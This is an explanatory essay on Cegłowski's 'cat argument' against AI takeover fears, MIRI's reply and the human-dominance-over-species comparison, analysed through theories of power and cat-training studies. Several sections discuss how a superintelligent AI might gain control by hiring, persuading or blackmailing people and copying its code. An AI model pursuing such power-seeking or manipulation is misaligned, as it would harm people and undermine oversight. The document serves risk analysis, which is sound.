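# Human dominance over other species as a reply to the argument that even a genius cannot command a cat

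## The cat argument and the reply from human dominance

The cat argument is an objection to the idea that an artificial mind far cleverer than any person could control people. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, put it forward in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He said that Stephen Hawking was among the most brilliant people then alive but could not get an unwilling cat into a carrier. On this argument, a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control. One answer, the species reply, is that failing to command individual animals matters little, because humans have used their abilities to decide what happens to whole species. For example, people cannot give a gorilla orders, but they decide whether gorillas keep their forests.

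Both arguments concern superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. This definition leaves open how much power such cognitive ability would bring, so the two sides can disagree about it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, instead define artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. On their definition, a superintelligence that loses a war against people is close to a contradiction, and the cat argument could only be about whether intelligence ever produces such a system.

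### What Cegłowski was attacking

Cegłowski was arguing against the case that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). The text of the talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), breaks that case into six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does; the space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an electronic mind would work at electronic speed; and such a mind would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. Together, these lead to a runaway process that ends in a machine far beyond human intelligence. Unless someone has tuned its values with great care, that machine will pursue goals that have no place for people. The usual example is a machine devoted to making paper clips, which destroys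 humanity because human blood contains usable iron.

The animals come in at a step that the six premises do not cover. The premises deliver a very intelligent machine, but disaster also requires the machine to get its way. In Cegłowski's summary it does so by modelling human emotions and intellect so well that it can talk people into giving it access to factories, made-to-order DNA or an internet connection. The three animal examples are aimed at this step. A listener could accept all six premises and still ask how thinking turns into control. (Cegłowski had eight other objections of substance, most of them to the premises themselves.)

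### Hawking, Einstein and the emus

Hawking, almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease, can only influence the cat. He knows a lot about cats and can model this one's behaviour, but Cegłowski says that none of this helps if the cat does not want to go in, even if Hawking had devoted his career to feline motivation instead of physics. Cegłowski expected the complaint that picking a disabled man was cheating. He replied that the disability makes the comparison fit, because an AI would also begin without a body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

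Cegłowski adds that an entity far more intelligent than humans might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat. Earlier in the talk, he doubts that intelligence works like processor speed, where a fast enough machine can emulate any slower one, whatever its design. If he is right, the intelligence gap that Bostrom treats as the source of the danger also gives the weaker side some protection, because manipulating someone well requires a good model of that person.

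In the Einstein's cat argument, the genius has a working body. Cegłowski describes Einstein as burly and muscular but still doubts he would win, because in a straight fight the cat "could do pretty well for itself". More importantly, he says, Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence. So even if Einstein won, his success would be due to his strength.

Cegłowski's emu example answers the objection that one man alone is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus on behalf of struggling farmers, but the birds scattered and the campaign failed. The more intelligent side had numbers, organisation, vehicles and weapons, and still lost. Cegłowski does not remark that the aim has also changed. The soldiers wanted to kill the emus, which required no cooperation from the birds, whereas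 Hawking and Einstein want a cat to do something.

### Two readings of the conclusion

Cegłowski's wording supports both a modest and a strong reading of his animal examples. On the modest reading, intelligence does not guarantee control. Most of his summary sentences are this cautious. He writes that an embodied AI "might struggle" to get its way, and that groups of people "can find themselves stymied" by less intelligent creatures. On the strong reading, intelligence gives little power over an unwilling party. His flat statement that there is nothing Hawking can do supports this reading, as does his remark that brute force does not depend on intelligence.

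The modest reading requires only that the chance of control stays below one, however wide the gap in intelligence. The strong reading requires that the chance hardly rises as the gap widens, so long as the other side is unwilling. A single disobedient cat is enough for the modest reading, because one counterexample refutes the claim that greater intelligence always brings control. The strong reading needs a pattern across many encounters, and Cegłowski offers two imagined cats and one historical episode, told humorously.

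The readings also weaken Bostrom's argument to different degrees. Cegłowski describes *Superintelligence* as a case that an intelligence explosion is both dangerous and inevitable, and the modest reading is enough to answer the claim of inevitability. But people who worry about AI seldom base their concern on certainty. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance that power-seeking AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 percent. Someone could accept the modest reading entirely and keep either estimate, whereas the strong reading, if true, would push both towards zero.

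*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes an academic argument similar to the strong reading. The paper divides any threat into a central system, which does the thinking, and a peripheral system, through which the thinking affects the world, such as a nuclear arsenal or plain words. How much harm can result depends on the peripheral system. The paper argues that, with the same peripheral system, a person working with a narrowly brilliant machine already poses much the same threat as a malevolent superintelligence would. The people and computers that control nuclear weapons are nowhere near superintelligent, and people with ordinary human brains talked the world into every war so far. But the comparison holds the peripheral system fixed, so it leaves open whether a more intelligent central system would acquire or invent a better one, which is a large part of the disagreement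 over the cat argument.

### The reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

On 13 January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published Matthew Gray's point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It gives each of the three animal examples a different kind of answer.

Gray responds to the example of Hawking's cat by arguing that lacking a body is a small handicap. Anyone with an internet connection can trade stocks, send email, hire freelancers or permanent staff, make phone calls and rent computing power, and a program could also copy its own source code elsewhere. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The cat would still not obey Hawking, but he could hire someone physically able to put it in the carrier.

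Gray replies to the Einstein's cat argument that force is unnecessary for anyone with time to set up operant conditioning, which is training an animal through consequences such as rewards. He gives more weight to the point that people are far more social and collaborative than cats and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. This makes a person easier than a cat to persuade, hire or blackmail through text or speech alone, with no physical threat. Gray also rejects Cegłowski's distinction between force and intelligence. He grants that book learning does not win fights, but argues that designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks.

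Gray argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party, and that the soldiers' failure against the emus in Australia was just one early encounter. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, then moved on to traps, poison and birth control. Gray thinks they could probably engineer a bioweapon that killed every rat if they did not fear the later consequences.

Gray discusses human dominance over other species only in a footnote to the emu section of the reply. Mosquitoes' survival might seem to show that flying and laying thousands of eggs can beat intelligence, but Gray describes a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who also father only sons, until too few females remain to sustain the population. Gray concludes that human dominance is imperfect but seems to be growing rapidly as people accumulate knowledge and develop new technologies.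 Something superhumanly good at research and engineering could increase its dominance faster and much further.

That is a brief argument from a trend. It does not mention gorillas, and Gray does not argue anywhere that commanding individual animals is the wrong test of power. MIRI's answer to the example of Hawking's cat was that Hawking could hire someone. Gray's point about Einstein's cat is even slightly at odds with the species reply, because it depends on people being unlike animals and easier to influence with words, while the species reply depends on people imagining themselves in the animals' place. Both could be true, but they describe quite different ways for an AI to gain power.

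Gray ends with five propositions and says that ceasing to believe any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. The strong reading of the cat argument nearly contradicts this. The modest reading is consistent with it, so if Cegłowski meant that one, he and Gray may disagree less than the tone of either piece suggests.

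### Where the gorillas come from

The gorilla comparison predates the cat argument. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack, although some of those animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He wrote that the fate of gorillas depends "more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing the book, widened the gorillas to "many animal species". Bostrom repeated the comparison on American public radio in January 2015; in the transcript, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), he says that the gorillas' fate is in human hands, and that muscles and claws are not the reason. Whether or not Cegłowski had this in mind, his examples of cats and emus are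 a reply to a comparison with animals that was already part of the case he was attacking.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, popularised the name "the gorilla problem". In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk filmed three months after Gray's reply, Russell (2017) used it for the problem of creating something more intelligent than one's own species. Russell says the ancestors of gorillas did this a few million years ago, and he imagines today's gorillas holding a meeting and agreeing that it was a terrible idea.

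Russell's later wording is harsher. In October 2019, he responded to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either. He added that this would be little comfort to chimpanzees and other species that "survive only because we deign to allow it". The NZ Herald quoted him as saying of gorillas, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

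Bostrom and Russell make slightly different claims. Bostrom claims that what happens to gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas. This could be true even if nobody had ever made a decision about gorillas, and loggers had wiped them out as a side effect of clearing the forest for timber. Russell's phrase "deign to allow" describes a permission that people knowingly grant and could withdraw. His claim is stronger, so evidence for Bostrom's does not necessarily support it.

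Carlsmith argues as follows in setting out the argument: humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because they are more intelligent, not because they are, say, physically stronger. So just as chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. He traces versions of the argument to Bostrom, Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord, and to Richard Ngo, who called it the "second species argument". Carlsmith finds it suggestive but "far from airtight".

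People still use both arguments. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk and retold the story of Hawking's cat. In an interview that year about calls to slow AI development, Russell said that chimpanzees cannot grasp how humans could make them extinct because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. In September 2026, the essayist Mike Brock objected in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness but does not establish which capacities would make people helpless before a machine.

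### The species reply as an argument

Neither Bostrom nor Russell put the comparison forward as an answer to the cat. Used as one, it runs like this:

1. People cannot command many animals.
2. People nonetheless decide those species' fates.
3. Cognitive advantage is the main reason they can.
4. What matters for catastrophe is control over outcomes, not obedience.
5. So failure to command is no evidence of safety.

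The opening premise concedes Cegłowski's point about the cat. On this view, he showed that intelligence does not secure obedience, which is another agent doing what it is told because it was told. The claim that people decide the fates of species then shifts the subject from one animal in one room to populations over decades. "Decide" is a strong word, closer to Russell than to Bostrom. A weaker version would be that people have dominance over a species, meaning a lasting, one-sided position in which its survival, numbers or range depend far more on what people do than people's depend on what it does. This version might hold even for a species whose fate nobody ever chose.

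The argument's application to AI depends on the premise that cognitive advantage caused human dominance. If something else caused it, people's record with other species would reveal little about what a cleverer machine could do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) states the standard view clearly, though it goes on to challenge the value of general intelligence. On this view, a bat's echolocation or a migratory bird's sense of direction serves one kind of problem, while human intelligence works across essentially all kinds, so people can adapt any niche to themselves instead of adapting to one. Cegłowski instead attributes this capacity more to a whole civilisation and its culture than to individual minds.

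The fourth premise is that someone worried about extinction or a permanent loss of power should look at outcome control, which is the ability to bring about a chosen result whether or not the other party cooperates. The reasoning is that either result could happen without anyone taking orders. Unlike the other premises, this one can't be settled by facts about animals.

The conclusion blocks only the inference from "a genius cannot make a cat obey" to "people would be safe from a superintelligence". It does not establish that a superintelligence would treat people as people have treated gorillas. For that, people would have to stand to the machine roughly as gorillas stand to people, and none of the five lines includes that claim. The modest reading of the cat argument is consistent with all five lines, because people can dominate a species despite any number of failures along the way. The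 strong reading is inconsistent with them, because if people decide the fates of unwilling species, and do so mainly because of their cognitive advantage, then intelligence confers a great deal of power over the unwilling.

The distinction between obedience and outcomes does not excuse the soldiers' failure against the emus, because the soldiers wanted an outcome, not obedience, and did not get it. Anyone who gives the species reply has to rely on the second premise and argue that people still determined how many emus would live and where, even though the soldiers failed. That is a claim about Australian history, and it could be false.

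## Obedience and control over outcomes as measures of power

The fourth premise of the species reply is that catastrophe depends on control over outcomes, not on obedience. Social theorists have long disagreed about which of these is power, and Arash Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) describes two rival conceptions. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined power as a person's means of obtaining some future good, which makes it a relation between an agent and a result. On the rival conception, power is something one agent has over another. Cegłowski's examples of Hawking and Einstein are mostly about power over another agent, and Bostrom's gorilla comparison is about results, so Cegłowski and Bostrom could each be right about the kind of power he discusses.

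### Four definitions

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, used separate words for control over outcomes and obedience. Power (*Macht*) is the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Domination (*Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control") is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Weber wanted the narrower term because almost any personal quality or circumstance might let someone impose his will. For example, a big bank might force other banks into a cartel, but Weber would call that domination only if the bank could also expect them to obey its orders simply because they were its orders.

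Weber is equally strict about obedience. The person obeying treats the command as reason enough to act, whatever he thinks of its merits. By this standard a cat that walks into a carrier because there is tuna inside has not obeyed anyone. An owner who picks up a struggling cat and shuts it in the carrier has carried out his will despite resistance, so he has power in Weber's sense but no domination. (Weber was writing about people, so applying his terms to a cat stretches them a little.)

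In his 1957 paper *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposes that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

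Dahl then expressed the amount of A's power as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. He supposes that a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and that a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. This subtraction is also a useful check on the species reply, because people decide what happens to a species only to the extent that something else would have happened without them.

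Dahl's measure M can be negative. In his example, a son who would have stayed at home goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. Owners whose cats disappear at the sight of the carrier are in the same position as the father. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, observed that a person who expects this kind of spite can exploit it by ordering the opposite of what he wants. Without such a plan, it is odd to call the effect power at all. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses an aspiring leader who orders people to march, and they loudly refuse. She caused the refusal but exercised no power, because she did not favour that result.

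The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of his book *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". By this definition, getting others to obey is only one of many ways to exercise power. When people destroy a habitat without aiming at the animals in it, Russell's definition excludes the effects on those animals, whereas Dahl's M can count them because it does not depend on what A intended.

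The political scientist Keith Dowding calls the two conceptions outcome power and social power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes both definitions. Outcome power is an actor's ability to produce, or help produce, a result. Social power is the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. An owner who lifts a cat into a carrier uses only outcome power, while one who puts tuna in the carrier uses something like social power, because the tuna changes what the cat stands to gain by going in.

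Dowding also separates power from luck, building on the political philosopher Brian Barry. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try. Someone has more power the more opposition he can face and still be decisive. Lukes and Haglund use Mexico and Costa Rica as an example. If Mexico's interests coincide more closely with those of the United States, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Likewise, an owner who wants his cat in its carrier is lucky if the cat likes to sleep there. Testing whether he has any power would require watching him with a cat that wants to stay out.

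Lukes and Haglund think that Dowding attributes too much to luck. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" when governments protect their interests without being asked. Lukes and Haglund reply that businesses constrain politicians just by operating normally, and that open opposition may never appear if powerful people have already determined others' options and the consequences of choosing them. An owner can do much the same to a cat by shutting every door and blocking the space under the bed, so that the carrier is the only dark place left. If the cat then walks in, the owner has got that result by arranging the room, though it might look like luck.

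### Why no single scale settles the matter

Riker compared five formal definitions of power and concluded that no more general formula was likely to unite them. Some measure control over results, and others measure the ability to make people obey. In one of his examples, three people have equal chances of influencing a result and no chance of influencing each other. Each has a power of one third on the measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised for voting bodies, but nobody has power over anyone on Dahl's measure. Gaining the ability to make people obey can also reduce control over results, because a person who becomes able to punish everyone else may drive them into a coalition against him.

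Bertrand Russell thought power was a quantity, but one that often can't be compared exactly. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one paints good pictures but stays poor while the other gets rich from bad ones, there is no way to estimate which has more power. Dahl had the same difficulty with an example from his own university. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power.

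The same is true of a shepherd whose dog always comes when called and an official who sets the number of wolves that may live in a province. So it would be a mistake to defend the fourth premise by insisting that power really is control over outcomes. Dowding himself told the interviewer Zan Boag that he has no definition of his own, and that it is fine to adopt one for a particular analysis without claiming it holds everywhere. This analysis is about catastrophe, so the relevant kind of power is whatever a catastrophe would require.

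### The pig, the donkey and the cat

Bertrand Russell thought that the forms of power are easiest to see in how people treat animals, because nobody thinks it necessary to disguise them there. In his first example, people hoist a squealing pig into a ship by a rope round its middle, which is direct physical power over its body. The proverbial donkey follows the carrot because people have persuaded it that doing so is in its interest. Performing animals fall between these two cases, since their trainers have formed habits in them by rewards and punishments. With sheep, people have to drag only the leader across the gangway, and the rest follow willingly.

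An owner with a cat carrier can use most of these methods, though not the one used on sheep, which needs a flock. Lifting the cat in uses force, as with the pig, and putting tuna in the carrier lures it, as with the donkey. Feeding the cat in the carrier every day for weeks trains it the way performing animals are trained. If the training works, the result is close to what Weber calls discipline, which is prompt and automatic obedience out of habit.

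Hawking's attempt to persuade his cat is comparable to leading the donkey with a carrot. Einstein could move his cat by force, like the pig, though Cegłowski dismissed brute force as having nothing to do with intelligence. If Einstein got the cat into the carrier this way, he would have exercised power as fully as any animal trainer under Bertrand Russell's definition, because he would have achieved the result he intended. Whether he needed intelligence to do it affects the source of his power but not the amount.

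Bertrand Russell gives each animal a human counterpart. The pig stands for military and police power, the donkey for propaganda, the performing animals for education, and the sheep for party politics, in which a revered leader is often in bondage to party bosses. He then applies the animals to Hitler's rise. The carrot is the Nazi programme, and the donkey is the lower middle class. The performing animals are the millions who gave the Nazi salute, and the pigs, "only so far as their misfortunes are concerned", are the victims in the concentration camps. The regime held these victims by physical force, which it could apply only because a great many other people believed in it or obeyed it. An agent may therefore need a lot of obedience from others even when it needs none from the people it harms.

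### What an owner can guarantee

Game theorists describe control over a result more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) defines a group of players, possibly just one, as effective for a set of outcomes if the group has a strategy that leads to an outcome in that set whatever strategies everyone else uses. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* likewise calls a coalition effective for a set of states if it can guarantee that the outcome of the game lies in that set.

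The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because the group has to pick its strategy first, and that one strategy has to work whatever the others do.

Suppose a cat's owner can call it or pick it up, the cat can comply or resist, and picking it up always works.

| | Cat complies | Cat resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner calls** | The cat walks into the carrier | The cat stays out |
| **Owner lifts** | The owner puts a calm cat in the carrier | The owner puts a struggling cat in the carrier |

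The owner is effective for "cat in carrier" because lifting the cat puts it inside whether or not it resists (both columns). He is not effective for "cat enters willingly", which happens only if he calls the cat and it doesn't resist (the top left cell).

By resisting, the cat can also guarantee that it does not enter the carrier willingly, but it has no strategy that guarantees it stays out. The owner therefore controls where the cat ends up, and the cat controls whether it goes there willingly. Which of them is in control depends on which result is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that outcomes in games can be described in more or less detail, and that no level of detail is right or wrong in advance.

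Cegłowski switches from outcomes to obedience partway through his argument. In his talk on Idle Words, Hawking "wants to get his cat into the cat carrier", an outcome that lifting the cat would achieve. But the moral he draws from Einstein's cat is that an embodied AI might struggle "to get us to do what it wants", which is about our conduct. As the table shows, evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because an owner can completely fail to make the cat obey and still get it into the carrier every time.

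An owner might also call the cat first and lift it into the carrier only if it refuses. Because he is ready to lift it, he has ensured the result before the cat moves, even if it then walks in by itself. Someone watching might object that he never controlled the result, because the cat chose it. Abizadeh describes a similar case, in which a farmer who needs rain owns a rainmaking machine. She plans to use it if the day stays dry, but it rains naturally and she leaves it idle. Abizadeh argues that she has ensured the rain without causing it. Likewise, the cat's obedience can accompany the owner's control over the outcome without being the source of it.

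### When lifting can fail

Real owners get scratched and lose their grip. An owner who sometimes fails to lift the cat is not effective for "cat in carrier" in the strict sense, because he cannot guarantee that outcome. Cegłowski could fairly point this out, since he doubted that Einstein would win. In such cases, it is more useful to ask how likely the owner is to get the cat into the carrier than whether he can guarantee it.

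If, to use invented numbers, a cat comes when called 5% of the time and a single attempt to lift it into a carrier works 60% of the time, then three independent attempts at lifting all fail with a probability of 0.4³ = 6.4%. The owner therefore has a 93.6% chance of getting the cat into the carrier within three attempts. Six attempts would raise that chance above 99%, though no number of attempts would raise it to 100%.

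Repetition also helps a weak method. If calls were independent, at least one of three would succeed 14.3% of the time, and it would take 54 calls to match three attempts at lifting. But calls are unlikely to be independent. A cat that ignored the first call because it hates the carrier will probably ignore the next 53 too.

The same doubt applies to lifting the cat. If the cat grows warier, so that the owner's chance of success falls from 60% to 30% and then 15%, at least one of three attempts succeeds only 76.2% of the time. If instead the owner learns to shut the door and fetch a towel, his chance might rise from 60% to 80% and then 90%, and at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.2% of the time. The result of a long contest therefore depends heavily on which side adapts faster. It also depends on whether the owner gets another try, since someone with a taxi waiting and time for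 one attempt has only a 60% chance.

Dahl's measure also applies to the same numbers, with the added assumption that the cat wanders into the carrier unprompted 1% of the time. The owner's power by calling is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. His power by lifting once is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 if the result is "cat in carrier". If the result is "cat walks in", his power by lifting is slightly below zero, because the cat cannot walk in while he is holding it. A critic who measures only what the cat does will correctly find that the owner has almost no power over the cat's behavior.

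### Hawking with an assistant

Hawking cannot lift a cat, so only the top row of the table is available to him. On the invented numbers, he succeeds 5% of the time, and in the strict sense he can guarantee nothing. An assistant who can lift cats and does what he asks makes the bottom row available too. Without any change in Hawking's intelligence or the cat's willingness, the chance of success rises to 60% with one attempt and 93.6% with three.

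In the theory of effectivity, a group can guarantee outcomes that none of its members can guarantee alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voting in the early European Economic Community, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country could pass or block a proposal alone, but France, Germany and Italy together could decide every such vote. It would be strange to say that Germany had no power just because it couldn't decide a vote by itself.

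Abizadeh defines social power as the capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. In the carrier case, the assistant helps and the cat resists. Abizadeh thinks Weber encouraged later writers to concentrate on resistance and forget assistance. The cat argument also leaves out assistance, because it includes only Hawking and the cat.

Obedience still matters when Hawking has an assistant, because he now needs the assistant's cooperation instead of the cat's. Like Cegłowski's AI without a body, he has to talk someone into helping. If the assistant agrees to help only nine times in ten, the chance of success after three attempts falls from 93.6% to about 84%.

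Hawking can usually get a person's help much more easily than a cat's obedience, because he needs one particular cat in the carrier, but anyone who can lift it will do as an assistant. Suppose he can ask five people, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. He can also pay them, as MIRI's reply to Cegłowski suggested, which is social power in Dowding's sense. He may not even have to ask. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without being told, so counting obeyed commands would miss some of his power.

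Dahl's definition also has trouble with cases where there are several possible helpers. If two assistants are each ready to lift the cat, neither makes a difference, since the other would have done it. In Abizadeh's example, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot, and any two of them would have been enough. None was decisive, but all took part in the killing, and Abizadeh concludes that Dahl's "would not otherwise do" leaves out power that people exercise together.

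### Goals that need willing cooperation

Outcome control in the owner's sense does not help with goals that depend on another party's willingness. Nobody can force another person to consent, because whatever the person does under force is not consent. The same is true of loyalty and of getting a cat to enter willingly. However strong one party becomes, the other can still withhold its willingness, though an owner can use food and patience to change what a cat wants.

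Labour is a mixed case, because a landowner who wants a ditch dug may not care whether the digger is willing but still needs him to dig. An owner can lift a cat into a carrier, but nobody can move the digger's arms through the whole job. People have extracted an enormous amount of work by force, but even forced labour works through threats, and the worker can refuse and take the consequences. He can hold back more easily when the work needs judgement or care. Employers deal with this mostly by leaving workers worse off if they refuse. Lukes and Haglund describe how American companies can penalise workers who try to form a union, and can drag out a dispute until the workers run out of the resources to continue. The company needs the labour, but it can choose which workers to hire and can often wait longer than they can.

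Ruling a population takes obedience on a large scale. Weber held that every true relation of domination includes a minimum of voluntary submission, meaning that the subjects have some interest in obeying, even a purely selfish one. To rule many people, a chief normally needs a staff he can rely on to carry out his policy and specific orders. Weber thought the bond between a chief and his staff was unstable if it rested on pay alone. Custom, affection and ideals strengthen it, but he thought they were not enough without a belief that the chief is entitled to give orders.

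Weber allows that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects if they are helpless and his staff share his interests against them. His examples are bodyguards, the Praetorians of ancient Rome, and the Red and White guards. The ruler still has to secure the guards' obedience, because he can manage without willing subjects for much longer than without willing guards. Weber says that how he secures it is highly significant for the structure of his rule.

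### What a catastrophe would require

None of the catastrophes Cegłowski describes requires the victims to cooperate at the last step. In the scenarios he mocks on Idle Words, a machine uses human bodies as raw material. In a passage he quotes from Bostrom, hidden factories release nerve gas all over the globe at once. The people in these stories are in the position of Bertrand Russell's pig. Being as stubborn as a cat, or facing a machine that couldn't understand them, would not protect them unless they also had some means of stopping it. The fourth premise is correct for this step, and Hawking's trouble with his cat is no reason to think people would be safe.

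The machine does need cooperation in the earlier steps, because before it has any factories it has to talk people into giving it access to them. It needs this cooperation only as a means, as Hawking needs an assistant. Cegłowski's argument is strongest here. The machine can try many people, as Hawking could, but a person who refuses can warn the others, and then its attempts are no longer independent. Riker's remark about coalitions against a punisher also applies, since people who learn that something is trying to gain power over them have a reason to unite.

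A permanent loss of power that leaves people alive may or may not depend on their obedience. An agent that only wanted to keep people out of important decisions could block them without their help. But one that wanted them to go on growing food, paying taxes or fighting wars would need their cooperation, and they could bargain by threatening to stop. The stronger side's dependence thus protects the weaker side. People who clear a forest for timber don't need any work from the gorillas in it, so the gorillas have nothing to withhold.

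The risk of catastrophe depends on an agent's control over outcomes, so obedience matters only as far as the agent needs somebody's cooperation to get that control. A genius's failure to persuade a cat to enter a carrier is therefore weak evidence of safety, because he could ask someone else to lift it in. The evidence would be much stronger if he had asked everyone he could reach and nobody had agreed to help.

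## What people can and cannot make a cat do

The species reply begins with the concession that there are many animals people cannot command. This is slightly too strong for cats, because people can teach many of them to do particular things on cue, usually for food. People also decide most of what happens to a pet cat without training it. Their control over unowned cats is much less consistent and depends heavily on where the cats live.

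### Training on cue

Matthew Gray's reply to Cegłowski for MIRI claimed that a person with time for operant conditioning can move a cat without force. In *Assessment of Clicker Training for Shelter Cats*, Kogan, Kolus and Schoenfeld-Tacher (2017) measured how much cats could learn through conditioning in two weeks. Two trainers in Colorado gave each of 100 shelter cats 15 five-minute sessions. When a cat did what the trainer wanted, the trainer sounded a clicker and then gave it a reward, such as tuna or chicken baby food. A few cats had no interest in food and worked for petting instead. The trainers taught four behaviours: touching a chopstick or finger with the nose, spinning round, sitting, and giving a "high-five" with a paw.

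Before and after the training, one of the trainers gave each cue five times in a row. A cat earned the top mark for an attempt if it performed the complete behaviour within two seconds. Its score was the median of the five marks, so a cat with the top score got at least three of the attempts right.

| Behaviour | Cats with the top score before training | Cats with the top score after training |
|---|---|---|
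| Touching the target | 48% | 79% |
| Spinning | 26% | 60% |
| High-five | 0% | 31% |
| Sitting | 10% | 27% |

Nearly half the cats touched the target before any training, presumably because cats sniff things that people hold in front of them, so the high success rate after training overstates what training achieved. Training raised the share by 31 percentage points, the same increase as for the high-five, which no cat gave beforehand. Subtracting the share before training from the share after it follows the method Dahl recommended for measuring power, applied to a group of cats instead of one student.

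Kogan and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from cats getting used to the place. The reviewers who scored the videos also knew which ones were recorded after training. The initial percentages for every behavior except targeting leave out cats that were too frightened to test or badly placed for the cue. Still, getting used to the place is unlikely to be enough to make a cat start giving high-fives on cue.

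The trainers did worst with the most reluctant cats. A quarter of the cats either would not leave their cages for the final test or were too fearful or aggressive for the trainer to lift out, and these had improved less on all four behaviours. Cats with little interest in food improved less on two of them. Cegłowski could fairly say that these are the unwilling cats he meant. But 75 minutes is a short time to teach four tricks, and longer training might have worked on some of the cats that failed.

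*I want them to live their best lives*, a study based on interviews with people who walk their cats, reports that many had taught the cat to sit or to come when called before taking it out, partly for safety. One French owner described teaching "come here" as really important. Their success shows that calling a cat can work, but it is a poor guide to what the average owner could do, because people who walk their cats probably have unusual patience and unusually willing cats.

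Food may not be the best reward for a cat. According to *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition*, a research review, most cats in the relevant experiments preferred human company to food, and people may think cats are untrainable because trainers offer the wrong reward.

### Getting a cat into a carrier

Pratsch and colleagues, at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna, ran a controlled trial on getting cats into carriers, the task Hawking fails at in Cegłowski's example. Stilwell describes the design in *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits* (2018). Twenty-two healthy cats each travelled by car for ten minutes in a hard plastic carrier, waited five minutes in a mock clinic and had a physical examination. The researchers then trained half of them for six weeks, in 28 sessions averaging eight minutes, and repeated the whole trip with both groups.

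Lombardi's *Study Shows Cat Carrier Training Reduces Stress* describes the seven steps of the training. The trainers first gave the cats food for approaching the bottom half of the carrier, then for stepping in and staying there. They added the top and later the door, which they closed for longer and longer while tossing treats through. Next they lifted the carrier and walked a few paces with it. The last three steps took place in a car, first with the engine off, then with it on, and finally on short drives. Only three of the 11 cats completed all seven steps in the time available, though the others reached the sixth or seventh.

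The trained cats were calmer on the second trip. They no longer panted or hid, and all 11 accepted treats, compared with four of the 11 untrained cats. Their examinations were shorter, and the number that resisted the rectal thermometer fell from six to two. They still mewed plaintively in the car. Both groups were less tense than on the first trip, so some of the change came from familiarity.

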